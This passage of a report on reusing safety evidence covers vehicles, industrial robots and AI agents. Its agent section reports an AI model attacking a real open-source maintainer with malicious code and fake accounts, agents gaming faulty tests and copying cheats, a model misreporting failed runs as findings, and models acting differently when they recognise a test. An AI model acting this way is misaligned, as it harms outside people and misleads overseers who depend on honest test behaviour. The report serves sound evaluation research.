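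- A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops in about 75 metres.
- A loaded truck that slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 120 metres.

The detector's test result supports the car's safety case but not the truck's, so the truck's developer must show that the detector works at a longer range or lower the truck's speed. Even the 100-metre test may need repeating if the sensors are mounted higher, on the truck's cab, because their angle to the road would be different. Engineers could keep the scenario descriptions, the interpretation of traffic rules and the hazard analysis methods, but would need new results for braking, the space a trailer takes up in a turn, and different loads.

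Software moved from highways to an off-road site such as a mine must operate in mostly different conditions. A record from paved roads with marked lanes contains few, if any, miles on loose gravel or in thick dust, so it gives a weak bound or none for those conditions. But new evidence may be easier to get. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a heavy truck in an open-pit mine, which is easier to develop and assess because it performs limited, well-understood tasks in a protected environment.

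Repetition also helps, because twenty trucks that each cover 250 miles a day on the same haul road complete 100,000 miles in 20 days, and almost all of those miles resemble the ones to come. Unlike a taxi company in San Francisco, the operator can also keep other people off the road. Bishop and colleagues put a self-moving factory crane in the same group, but warn that safety requirements can be high even in a simple environment. For example, a vehicle that carries dangerous materials around a chemical plant may need to be extremely reliable.

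## Industrial robots approved one installation at a time

The same model of robot arm may weld car doors in one factory and pack chocolates in another. Its maker can't test it everywhere customers will use it, so the industry divides the safety work. The maker tests the arm, and an integrator, the company that builds the arm into a production line, assesses the finished installation.

### From the arm to the working cell

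The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 treats the arm as an incomplete machine and sets requirements for its design and for the information its maker supplies (ISO, 2025). Part 2 is for integrators (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*). It covers the "robot application", which includes the arm, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery (ISO, 2025).

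An arm typically reaches a factory like this:

1. The maker tests the arm and states its limits, such as the heaviest load it can carry and how long it takes to stop.
2. The integrator chooses a tool, a layout and a program, then assesses the risks to everyone who will operate, clean or repair the cell.
3. The integrator adds fences or sensors and adjusts the arm's own safety functions, such as its speed limit.
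4. The integrator checks the guards and settings in the finished cell. If people may touch the moving robot, the integrator also checks how hard it can press on them.
5. The factory receives the cell with an instruction handbook.

ISO explains that the hazards of robots are well known, but the sources of those hazards are often unique to one application. An arm that carries a small, hot metal bolt can do more harm than one that carries a large box of paper tissues. For the same reason, Part 2 does not use the term "collaborative robot". Under the standard, an integrator can validate only a complete application as collaborative, even if the manufacturer advertises the arm as safe to work beside.

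European law makes a similar division. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines partly completed machinery as an assembly that can't perform a specific application by itself. An arm sold without a tool or a task fits that definition. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and signs a declaration of incorporation, which covers only the requirements relevant to the arm. Whoever completes the machine assesses it as a whole, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

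The integrator therefore receives the arm with test results but no judgment that it is safe to use. Railways also separate a product's safety case from each installation's, but they have an intermediate safety case for a whole class of uses, which the robot standard lacks.

### What changes in January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It keeps the directive's category of partly completed machinery but deals more explicitly with software. For example, a program sold separately to detect people near a robot can itself count as a safety component under the new rules.

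The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain further protection, such as a guard that involves altering the safety controls. Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's duties for what it affects. A factory that replaces a gripper with a blade could take on these duties.

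Some types of machine need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the machine must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. Its manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate limited to cybersecurity, AI safety, or both. This lets the manufacturer formally reuse the old assessment, which is possible because the authorities have identified which requirements are new.

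The standards are less ready. At the time of the April 2026 meeting, experts were still checking about 670 existing standards against the regulation, and guidance on cybersecurity and AI was pending. The European edition of ISO 10218-1 maps its clauses only to the old directive, and marks noise and the hazards of moving machinery from place to place as not covered.

In July 2026 the European Union also removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves machinery without AI-specific law in the meantime. However, the same amendment postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in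 regulated products to the same date. The paper's concern that the new machinery requirements might be weaker is harder to dismiss, because nobody has seen their final text.

### The same arm with a gripper and with a blade

Suppose a manufacturer has tested a robot arm with loads of up to 10 kg (the numbers in this example are invented). At full speed, the arm stops within 0.4 seconds when carrying 4 kg and within 0.5 seconds when carrying 8 kg. A force limit prevents it from pressing on anything with more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg sack.

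An integrator first fits the arm with a gripper to pack plastic bottles next to a worker. The gripper's rounded pads touch a person over at least 5 square centimetres, so the pressure is at most 20 newtons per square centimetre. The integrator measures the pressure with the real gripper and bottles and compares it with the standard's contact limits. If the cell passes and the other hazards are under control, it may not need a fence.

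The factory later replaces the gripper with a knife for trimming rubber seals. Its edge is 40 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide, an area of 0.04 square centimetres. The same 100 newtons now produce 2,500 newtons per square centimetre, 125 times as much. The force limit still works as it did in the maker's tests, but the knife would cut a worker's hand long before the force reached 100 newtons.

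To keep people away from the knife, the integrator decides to use a sensor that stops the arm when someone approaches. The sensor takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.5 seconds to stop because the knife and its mount weigh 8 kg. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in those 0.6 seconds. The sensor must detect people at least that far beyond the knife's reach, plus an allowance for the arm's own movement and for measurement errors.

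| Maker's test result | With the gripper | With the blade |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time for each load | Still serves | Still serves, using the figure for 8 kg |
| Brakes hold the arm if the power fails | Still serves, but the gripper might drop a bottle | Still serves |
| The arm presses with at most 100 newtons | Helps to protect the worker, once the integrator has measured the pressure | Still true, but gives no protection from cuts |

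The integrator has to assess the blade's other hazards from scratch. The blade might snap or throw offcuts, and a worker could be cut while changing it, even with the power off.

The stopping times are easy to reuse because the maker gave the load and speed for each one. If the knife and mount weighed 12 kg, the integrator would see at once that the tests didn't cover them. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance software had no stated limit like this to check.

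### When the robot can choose its own movements

A conventional robot repeats a fixed program, so the integrator can watch every movement before letting a worker near the robot. Some newer robots instead run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *PolaRiS* (2025) calls such policies "generalist" if they can perform many tasks.

If the bottle-packing arm has such a policy and there is a knife on the bench, the arm may pick up the knife when a worker tells it to open a box. The gripper cell then has the hazards of a blade cell, although nobody has changed the tool or called the integrator.

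ISO counts the task program as part of the application. If a worker's typed instruction can amount to a new task program, a factory might create several new applications in a morning, and nobody would validate them all. The Machinery Regulation raises a similar difficulty because it treats a machine that lacks software for a specific application as complete, as long as the manufacturer foresaw that application. But a general policy appeals to customers partly because its maker doesn't have to foresee each use.

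An integrator can avoid relying on the policy by putting the arm behind a fence or having a separate system limit its speed. The necessary distance still depends on the arm's reach and stopping time, whatever the policy outputs, although the fence must also stop anything the arm might throw. This keeps the old division of work but loses much of the benefit of a robot that could do varied tasks among people.

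### How well simulated tests predict real ones

To let people work beside such a robot, an integrator would need evidence about the policy itself. Collecting it on real robots is slow, because someone has to set up each trial, watch for danger and judge the result. *X2Real* (2026) adds that results are hard to reproduce because robots, surroundings and test procedures differ between institutions. Researchers have therefore measured how closely simulated results match real ones.

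*RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that is a neural network trained to predict what happens when a robot moves. The researchers ran eight policies in it from the same starting conditions as RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.970. Agreement improved as the researchers added trials in more varied surroundings and tasks.

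*DREAM* (2026) reconstructed a workspace in simulation and tested three policies on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit. It used matching object positions and the same definition of success in simulation and reality. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks, and the simulation ranked the policies correctly on both. But in five of the six comparisons, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one.

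Correlations can be high despite errors like these. If three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of simulated trials and in 50%, 70% and 90% of real ones, the correlation is perfect even though every simulated score is 10 points too low. A developer can still use the simulator to choose the best policy, but an integrator who needs the actual failure rate can't get it that way.

The number of policies also matters, because random guessing would rank three policies correctly one time in six. The *RoboWorld* result covers eight, so it is much stronger evidence about rankings. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, because recreating many simulated scenes accurately in the real world is very difficult. Two of its three policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both.

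*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.91, for four types of policy on three tasks, each at several levels of difficulty. However, its simulated success rates were close to the real ones, so it may be the more useful simulator for an integrator.

These correlations come from running the same policies on matching tasks in simulation and in reality. They don't show that a policy tested on one arm will work on another, or that success at packing fruit predicts success with glass jars. They also measure task success rather than safety. In a success rate, dropping a block and swinging the arm at a worker both count as one failure.

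Dangerous movements are rare enough that a few hundred trials may not include one. If a robot completes 100 trials without a dangerous movement, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3% per trial. At that bound, a robot that performs 1,000 tasks a day would make about 30 dangerous movements a day.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone. In the knife example, a sensor had to detect people at least 0.96 metres away. If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall did the same job and could fall in any direction, that distance would grow to about 2.7 metres, or more if the robot were holding the knife at arm's length.

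Most existing robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable without active control, according to a report on humanoids from the engineering association IEEE (2025). According to BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

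ISO is drafting a standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, which has reached the committee stage. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* also lists it as a planned European standard. The draft covers only the robot, in workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, and ISO plans a separate second part on integration. The committee is therefore extending the arrangement for fixed arms to robots that may not have a fixed task.

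Other standards are also unfinished. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a trade guide examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published when the guide was written. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), likewise found that standards lag behind the technology.

China is moving faster. Its market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoid robots, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028. But the government also wants to be able to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000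 units by the end of 2026, so many robots could be in use before most of the planned standards exist.

### Who answers for the cell

The main strength of the robot industry's arrangement is that a named company, the integrator, is responsible for the complete installation. It must compare the arm's limits with the tool, the layout and the people in the cell, and then sign for the result, a duty nobody had on Ariane 5.

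It is hard to tell how many accidents this prevents. A contractor studying accidents with high-risk machinery for the European Commission had to work with inconsistent national data with few details. National governments and industry representatives wanted the study to establish whether the machine itself had caused each accident.

An integrator can also be responsible for a learned model's behaviour without having a good way to check it. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record of whether the fault lay with the sensors, the training data or the AI system. An integrator who bought a robot policy from another company could be in the same position. Under the Machinery Regulation, authorities can ask a manufacturer for source code when they need it to check compliance,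 but they can predict little from a neural network's code about how the network will respond to a person crouching behind a box.

A manufacturer can list a robot arm's stopping time for every load because load and speed are easy to measure and have known limits. Nobody can similarly list everything a general policy might do with a knife. Until someone finds a substitute for that list, an integrator has good grounds to approve a robot running such a policy if it works behind a suitable fence, but much weaker grounds to let it work beside people.

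## AI agents tested in one setting and used in another

An integrator can put a robot behind a fence without predicting everything it might do. A company often can't isolate an AI agent this way, because the agent is useful only if it can send messages, change files or spend money. The company therefore relies on evaluations that someone else ran in another setting. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well such results hold when the setting changes.

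### What an evaluation consists of

Suppose a firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Its developer tested the agent on 200 invoices in a closed copy of an accounting system, and it handled 196 of them (98%) correctly. That rate was measured under the conditions in the middle column of this table, most of which the firm will change.

| Part | In the test | At the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version | The same version, until the developer updates it |
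| Instructions | "Pay every valid invoice" | The same sentence and four pages of company policy |
| Tools and permissions | A copy of the accounts, no internet | A live bank account, email and the web |
| Surrounding software | The developer's own | The firm's, with different rules on what the agent remembers and when it must ask a person |
| Tasks | One tidy invoice at a time | A week's invoices, some disputed, with another agent's notes attached |
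| Scoring | A program compares every payment with the right answer | An accountant looks at a few payments a month |

The test measures an agent's capability, or what it can do. It doesn't show whether the agent would pay an apparently fraudulent invoice just to finish the batch. That depends on the agent's disposition, or what it tends to do when it has several options. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) treats this as a question of alignment, or whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

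The earlier cases in this report mostly concerned capability, because equipment such as a train's brakes has no disposition. An AI agent's safety depends on both its capability and its disposition, and a single score can mix them. If an agent commits no fraud in a test, it may be unwilling to, or it may not have found a way. An unwilling agent might stay honest when the firm gives it better tools, but one that only lacked the means might not.

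### Asking about an attack and watching for one

In July 2026, AISI tested whether several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge by retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left the agents connected to the internet and turned off some safety filters to see the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its own model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs.

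In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

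During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The experiment relied on a common feature of agent software. When the record of a long task becomes too long for a model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from the summary.

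1. The researchers had the software summarise the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the tools' responses, so nothing reached anyone outside.
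4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its rate of attack did not fall, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

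An assessor who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have correctly concluded that it understood the limits of the test, but that finding would not have helped predict what the model did next.

The researchers replayed the incident with six other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in circumstances where they also said an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. So small changes in the setting of an interview can also change its results.

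The models' written reasoning partly explains this behaviour. Each model considered possible harm in between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it attacked. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported carrying on.

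Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They had no access to the details of that training, so this is a hypothesis.

### What a score of zero can mean

The same team then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of earlier, failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

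| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

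Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on a network with fewer obstacles, or how a more capable successor would behave on the same network. Its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may partly explain this.

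GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver an attack in at most 1% of the new scenarios, but all three frequently continued the attack in the replay. The replay gave them a nearly complete plan, whereas in the new scenarios they had to develop one. An agent that hardly ever starts an attack may therefore still finish one it inherits, which matters to any firm whose agents take over each other's work.

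The 60% for Mythos 5 doesn't transfer easily either. In the original challenge, the model took unsanctioned action of any kind in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The new scenarios were similar exercises, but the researchers had built them to study this behaviour. iTnews reports AISI as saying that its test conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that they tested only cybersecurity challenges and have no evidence about other work. Their figures show that several models share the disposition, but the invoice firm can't use those figures to estimate how often to expect trouble.

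### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Developers usually test an agent alone, but customers increasingly run agents in groups whose members read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how much this changes the agents' behaviour, using about 20,000 agents built on six commercial models. Vaid registered the plans for all 17 experiments in advance.

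Each agent had to write a program and submit it to a set of automatic tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by rigging its code to produce the answer the faulty test expected. Agents in teams could also open a shared file that listed their teammates' previous submissions and labelled each one accepted or rejected.

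These results are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Setting | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, with a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with that sentence and an empty file | 33% |
| In a team, without that sentence and with an empty file | 6% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the file | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the file | 94% |

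Being on a team did not by itself make agents more or less likely to cheat. One sentence about how the tests worked led many agents to cheat, whether or not they had teammates, and nearly all the rest cheated after seeing a successful cheat. The developer of such an agent could truthfully report a cheating rate of 7%, while a customer could see 94% with the same model and the same rule against cheating.

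Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission to cheat, or the teammate's code may simply show them how. Both seem to play a part. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still went on to cheat. The second explanation concerns capability, so a low cheating rate among agents working alone partly reflects that some hadn't worked out how to cheat.

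A teammate's cheat affected some models much more than others. The next table shows the effect of adding one accepted cheat to the file.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

When no earlier cheat had appeared, gpt-4.1 cheated about half as often as gpt-5.6-terra, so a buyer comparing the models in that setting would choose gpt-4.1. After one accepted cheat, the rates changed enough to reverse the ranking, and gpt-4.1 cheated much more often than gpt-5.6-terra.

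Some of Vaid's results are more reassuring. When a new agent tackled a second problem knowing only what its predecessor had written down, it cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if the predecessor had seen an empty file. The gap was wider, at 70% against 32%, when the same agent went on to the second problem in the same conversation. An operator who starts a new conversation for each job may therefore be able to rely more on tests of single agents.

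Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the file had marked a cheat as accepted, warnings worked much less well, and 82% of agents cheated despite one.

Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating can spread between agents but does not always do so.

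In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In a Google DeepMind study, nobody planted the cheat. One research agent found a gap in the program that checked its mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agent could turn an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

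The agents "solved" the 34 remaining problems with false proofs in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the rest.

Groups may seem to corrupt agents more than they do if the agents that find a cheat were already looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

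### Benchmark scores and ordinary work

Capability tests raise less alarming questions, but a company that buys an agent because of its benchmark score is still reusing a test result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on its own staff's work, so a model's index score can be compared directly with its performance on that work.

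In the October 2026 round, six models worked on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's researchers marked each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those expectations on average. The two models also had similar scores on the index, 164 and 166, when Astra came out, so in that round the index was a fair guide to which models would do similarly well.

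In November, Hong (2026) tested the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models led the index with roughly equal scores, but Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead on Epoch's tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on those tasks, the same as its predecessor, even though it scored higher on the index.

Eleven tasks is a small sample. If the November round was about the same size, a single task on which one model scored full marks and the other none would account for 9 of the 17 points. But another wide-ranging test also suggests that models that tie on an index can still differ greatly. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Two careful tests would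 therefore lead a customer to opposite choices between these two models.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject and finds that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it by three points in software engineering. Buyers can learn more from the score for the subject closest to their own work than from the overall score.

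Testing an agent on the relevant part of a job may not be enough if the job is poorly defined. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A benchmark that scored only the analysis might have missed this error, because it lay in the experiment's design.

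A score of 65% also doesn't mean that an agent can do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a stricter measure, the share of real freelance projects on which an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. When the benchmark began, the best agent reached 2.5%. The centre also ran the newer models with better surrounding software, so the models alone may not account for all of the increase.

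### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human professional. METR's earlier work found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but almost all the tasks came from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore compares those tasks with benchmarks in other fields.

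Horizons in mathematics contests, scientific questions and video understanding were broadly similar to those in software. But when agents had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were about a hundred times shorter. A model that could handle 90-minute programming tasks half the time would manage only one-minute screen tasks at the same rate. The programming result would badly mislead a firm that bought the agent to click through an old accounting program.

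Agents' rate of improvement carried over from software to other fields much better than their level of ability did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. A planner could reasonably use the software trend to guess how fast agents will improve at office work, but would need to measure separately how good they are at it now.

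METR also compares its horizons to the work of someone new to a job, such as a contractor hired online. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because that employee knows the firm, its customers and its files.

METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours, still on largely software tasks. With such rapid growth, a task that an agent failed last year may now be easy, so old results go out of date in a helpful direction. Results about dispositions can go out of date in a harmful direction, as with the attacks that practical barriers had prevented.

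### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

Developers have long tested and trained language models through conversation. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) contains evidence both for and against relying on chat tests to assess an agent.

The researchers trained models on programming tasks that allowed cheating, for example by ending a test program early so that it reported success. At intervals they gave each model three kinds of test: chat-like questions, agent scenarios involving blackmail or offers to steal data, and a realistic coding job that it could sabotage. As soon as a model cheated successfully in more than 2% of its attempts, its scores worsened on all the tests at once. At this stage, a chat test would have given a good warning of how the model would behave with tools.

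The researchers then applied standard safety training, which uses chat-like prompts. Afterward, the models behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in the agent scenarios, so the chat test no longer indicated how they would behave as agents.

The value of a chat test depends on how the developer trained the model. If the training and the test use similar conversations, a good result may show only that the training worked in conversation. An agent benchmark has the same problem if developers train on very similar tasks.

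The software around a model can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen because they tended to provoke misbehaviour. To compare Astra fairly with other companies' models, it ran all of them in the same generic software and left out protections that its own products include, such as an automatic review of the agent's actions and a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Astra caused fewer bad outcomes than the other models, and even fewer with the protections on.

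The generic test is the right one for comparing models, but it doesn't reflect the set-up most of OpenAI's customers use. The result with protections does, as long as customers keep those protections on. The invoice firm uses its own software and its own confirmation rules, so it matches neither set-up and would have to run the test again.

### When a model recognises the test

An operating system runs the same code on a test bench as in a train, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This weakens the case for reusing its test scores, even if the test otherwise resembles the setting where the model will be used.

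In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from training.

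Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody would suffer, so its 32% attack rate might overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. The low rates of models that suspected an alignment test might be underestimates.

Researchers measure how often models recognize tests mainly by reading their reasoning, which probably misses some cases. Failure First lists unspoken test awareness at about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model said it was an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned one unprompted, though the question may have suggested the answer.

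A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic found four incidents in which an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, unaware that a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI now recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model describes its surroundings as simulated, since it may describe real surroundings the same way.

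Some behaviour appears only after testing ends. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the most concerning behaviour emerged later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network were hard to examine in 24 hours. Anthropic had relied on the review's result in a setting that the review could only partly reproduce, and it discovered the behaviour because it was still monitoring the model.

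### A model that behaved consistently

Claude Opus 5.5's results are the best evidence that a disposition can carry over from one setting to another. The model did not attack in AISI's replay or deliver any malicious code in the 100 scenarios. In Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. The two research teams worked separately and tested quite different temptations.

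This is encouraging, but 84 cases without a cheat are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. Opus 5.5 also sometimes inferred that AISI might be testing its alignment, so the absence of cheating there might not extend to ordinary work. And a customer couldn't safely assume that a different model from the same company would avoid cheating. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

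### An operational design domain for an agent

AI agents have no widely adopted counterpart to ISO 34503, the standard that gives car developers common headings for describing an operational design domain (ODD). Companies do restrict who can use their models and for what purposes. For example, iTnews reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme for defensive cybersecurity. But unlike an ODD, these restrictions don't state the conditions in which the developer has evidence that the agent works safely.

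The invoice firm could write a rough ODD for its own agent:

- it pays invoices of up to £5,000, from suppliers already on file
- it starts a new conversation for each batch
- it cannot read other agents' work
- it has no access to the web
- a person confirms any change to a supplier's bank details

Ordinary software can enforce every restriction on this list, and each one excludes a condition that the firm has not tested. They also make the agent less useful, because it can't search the web or share notes.

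Other conditions are much harder to put into an ODD. Vaid's agents went from rarely cheating to cheating almost half the time because of one sentence about how the tests worked. Any sentence in a firm's four pages of policy might also change an agent's behavior. Nobody knows in advance which ones to list, whereas road engineers can at least agree that rain and darkness affect a camera.

A driverless shuttle also has to detect when it has left its ODD and then pull over. Mythos 5 failed at the equivalent task. Despite written evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise, it often reasoned that this was not the case. Operators should therefore not rely on the agent to judge whether it is still within its limits.

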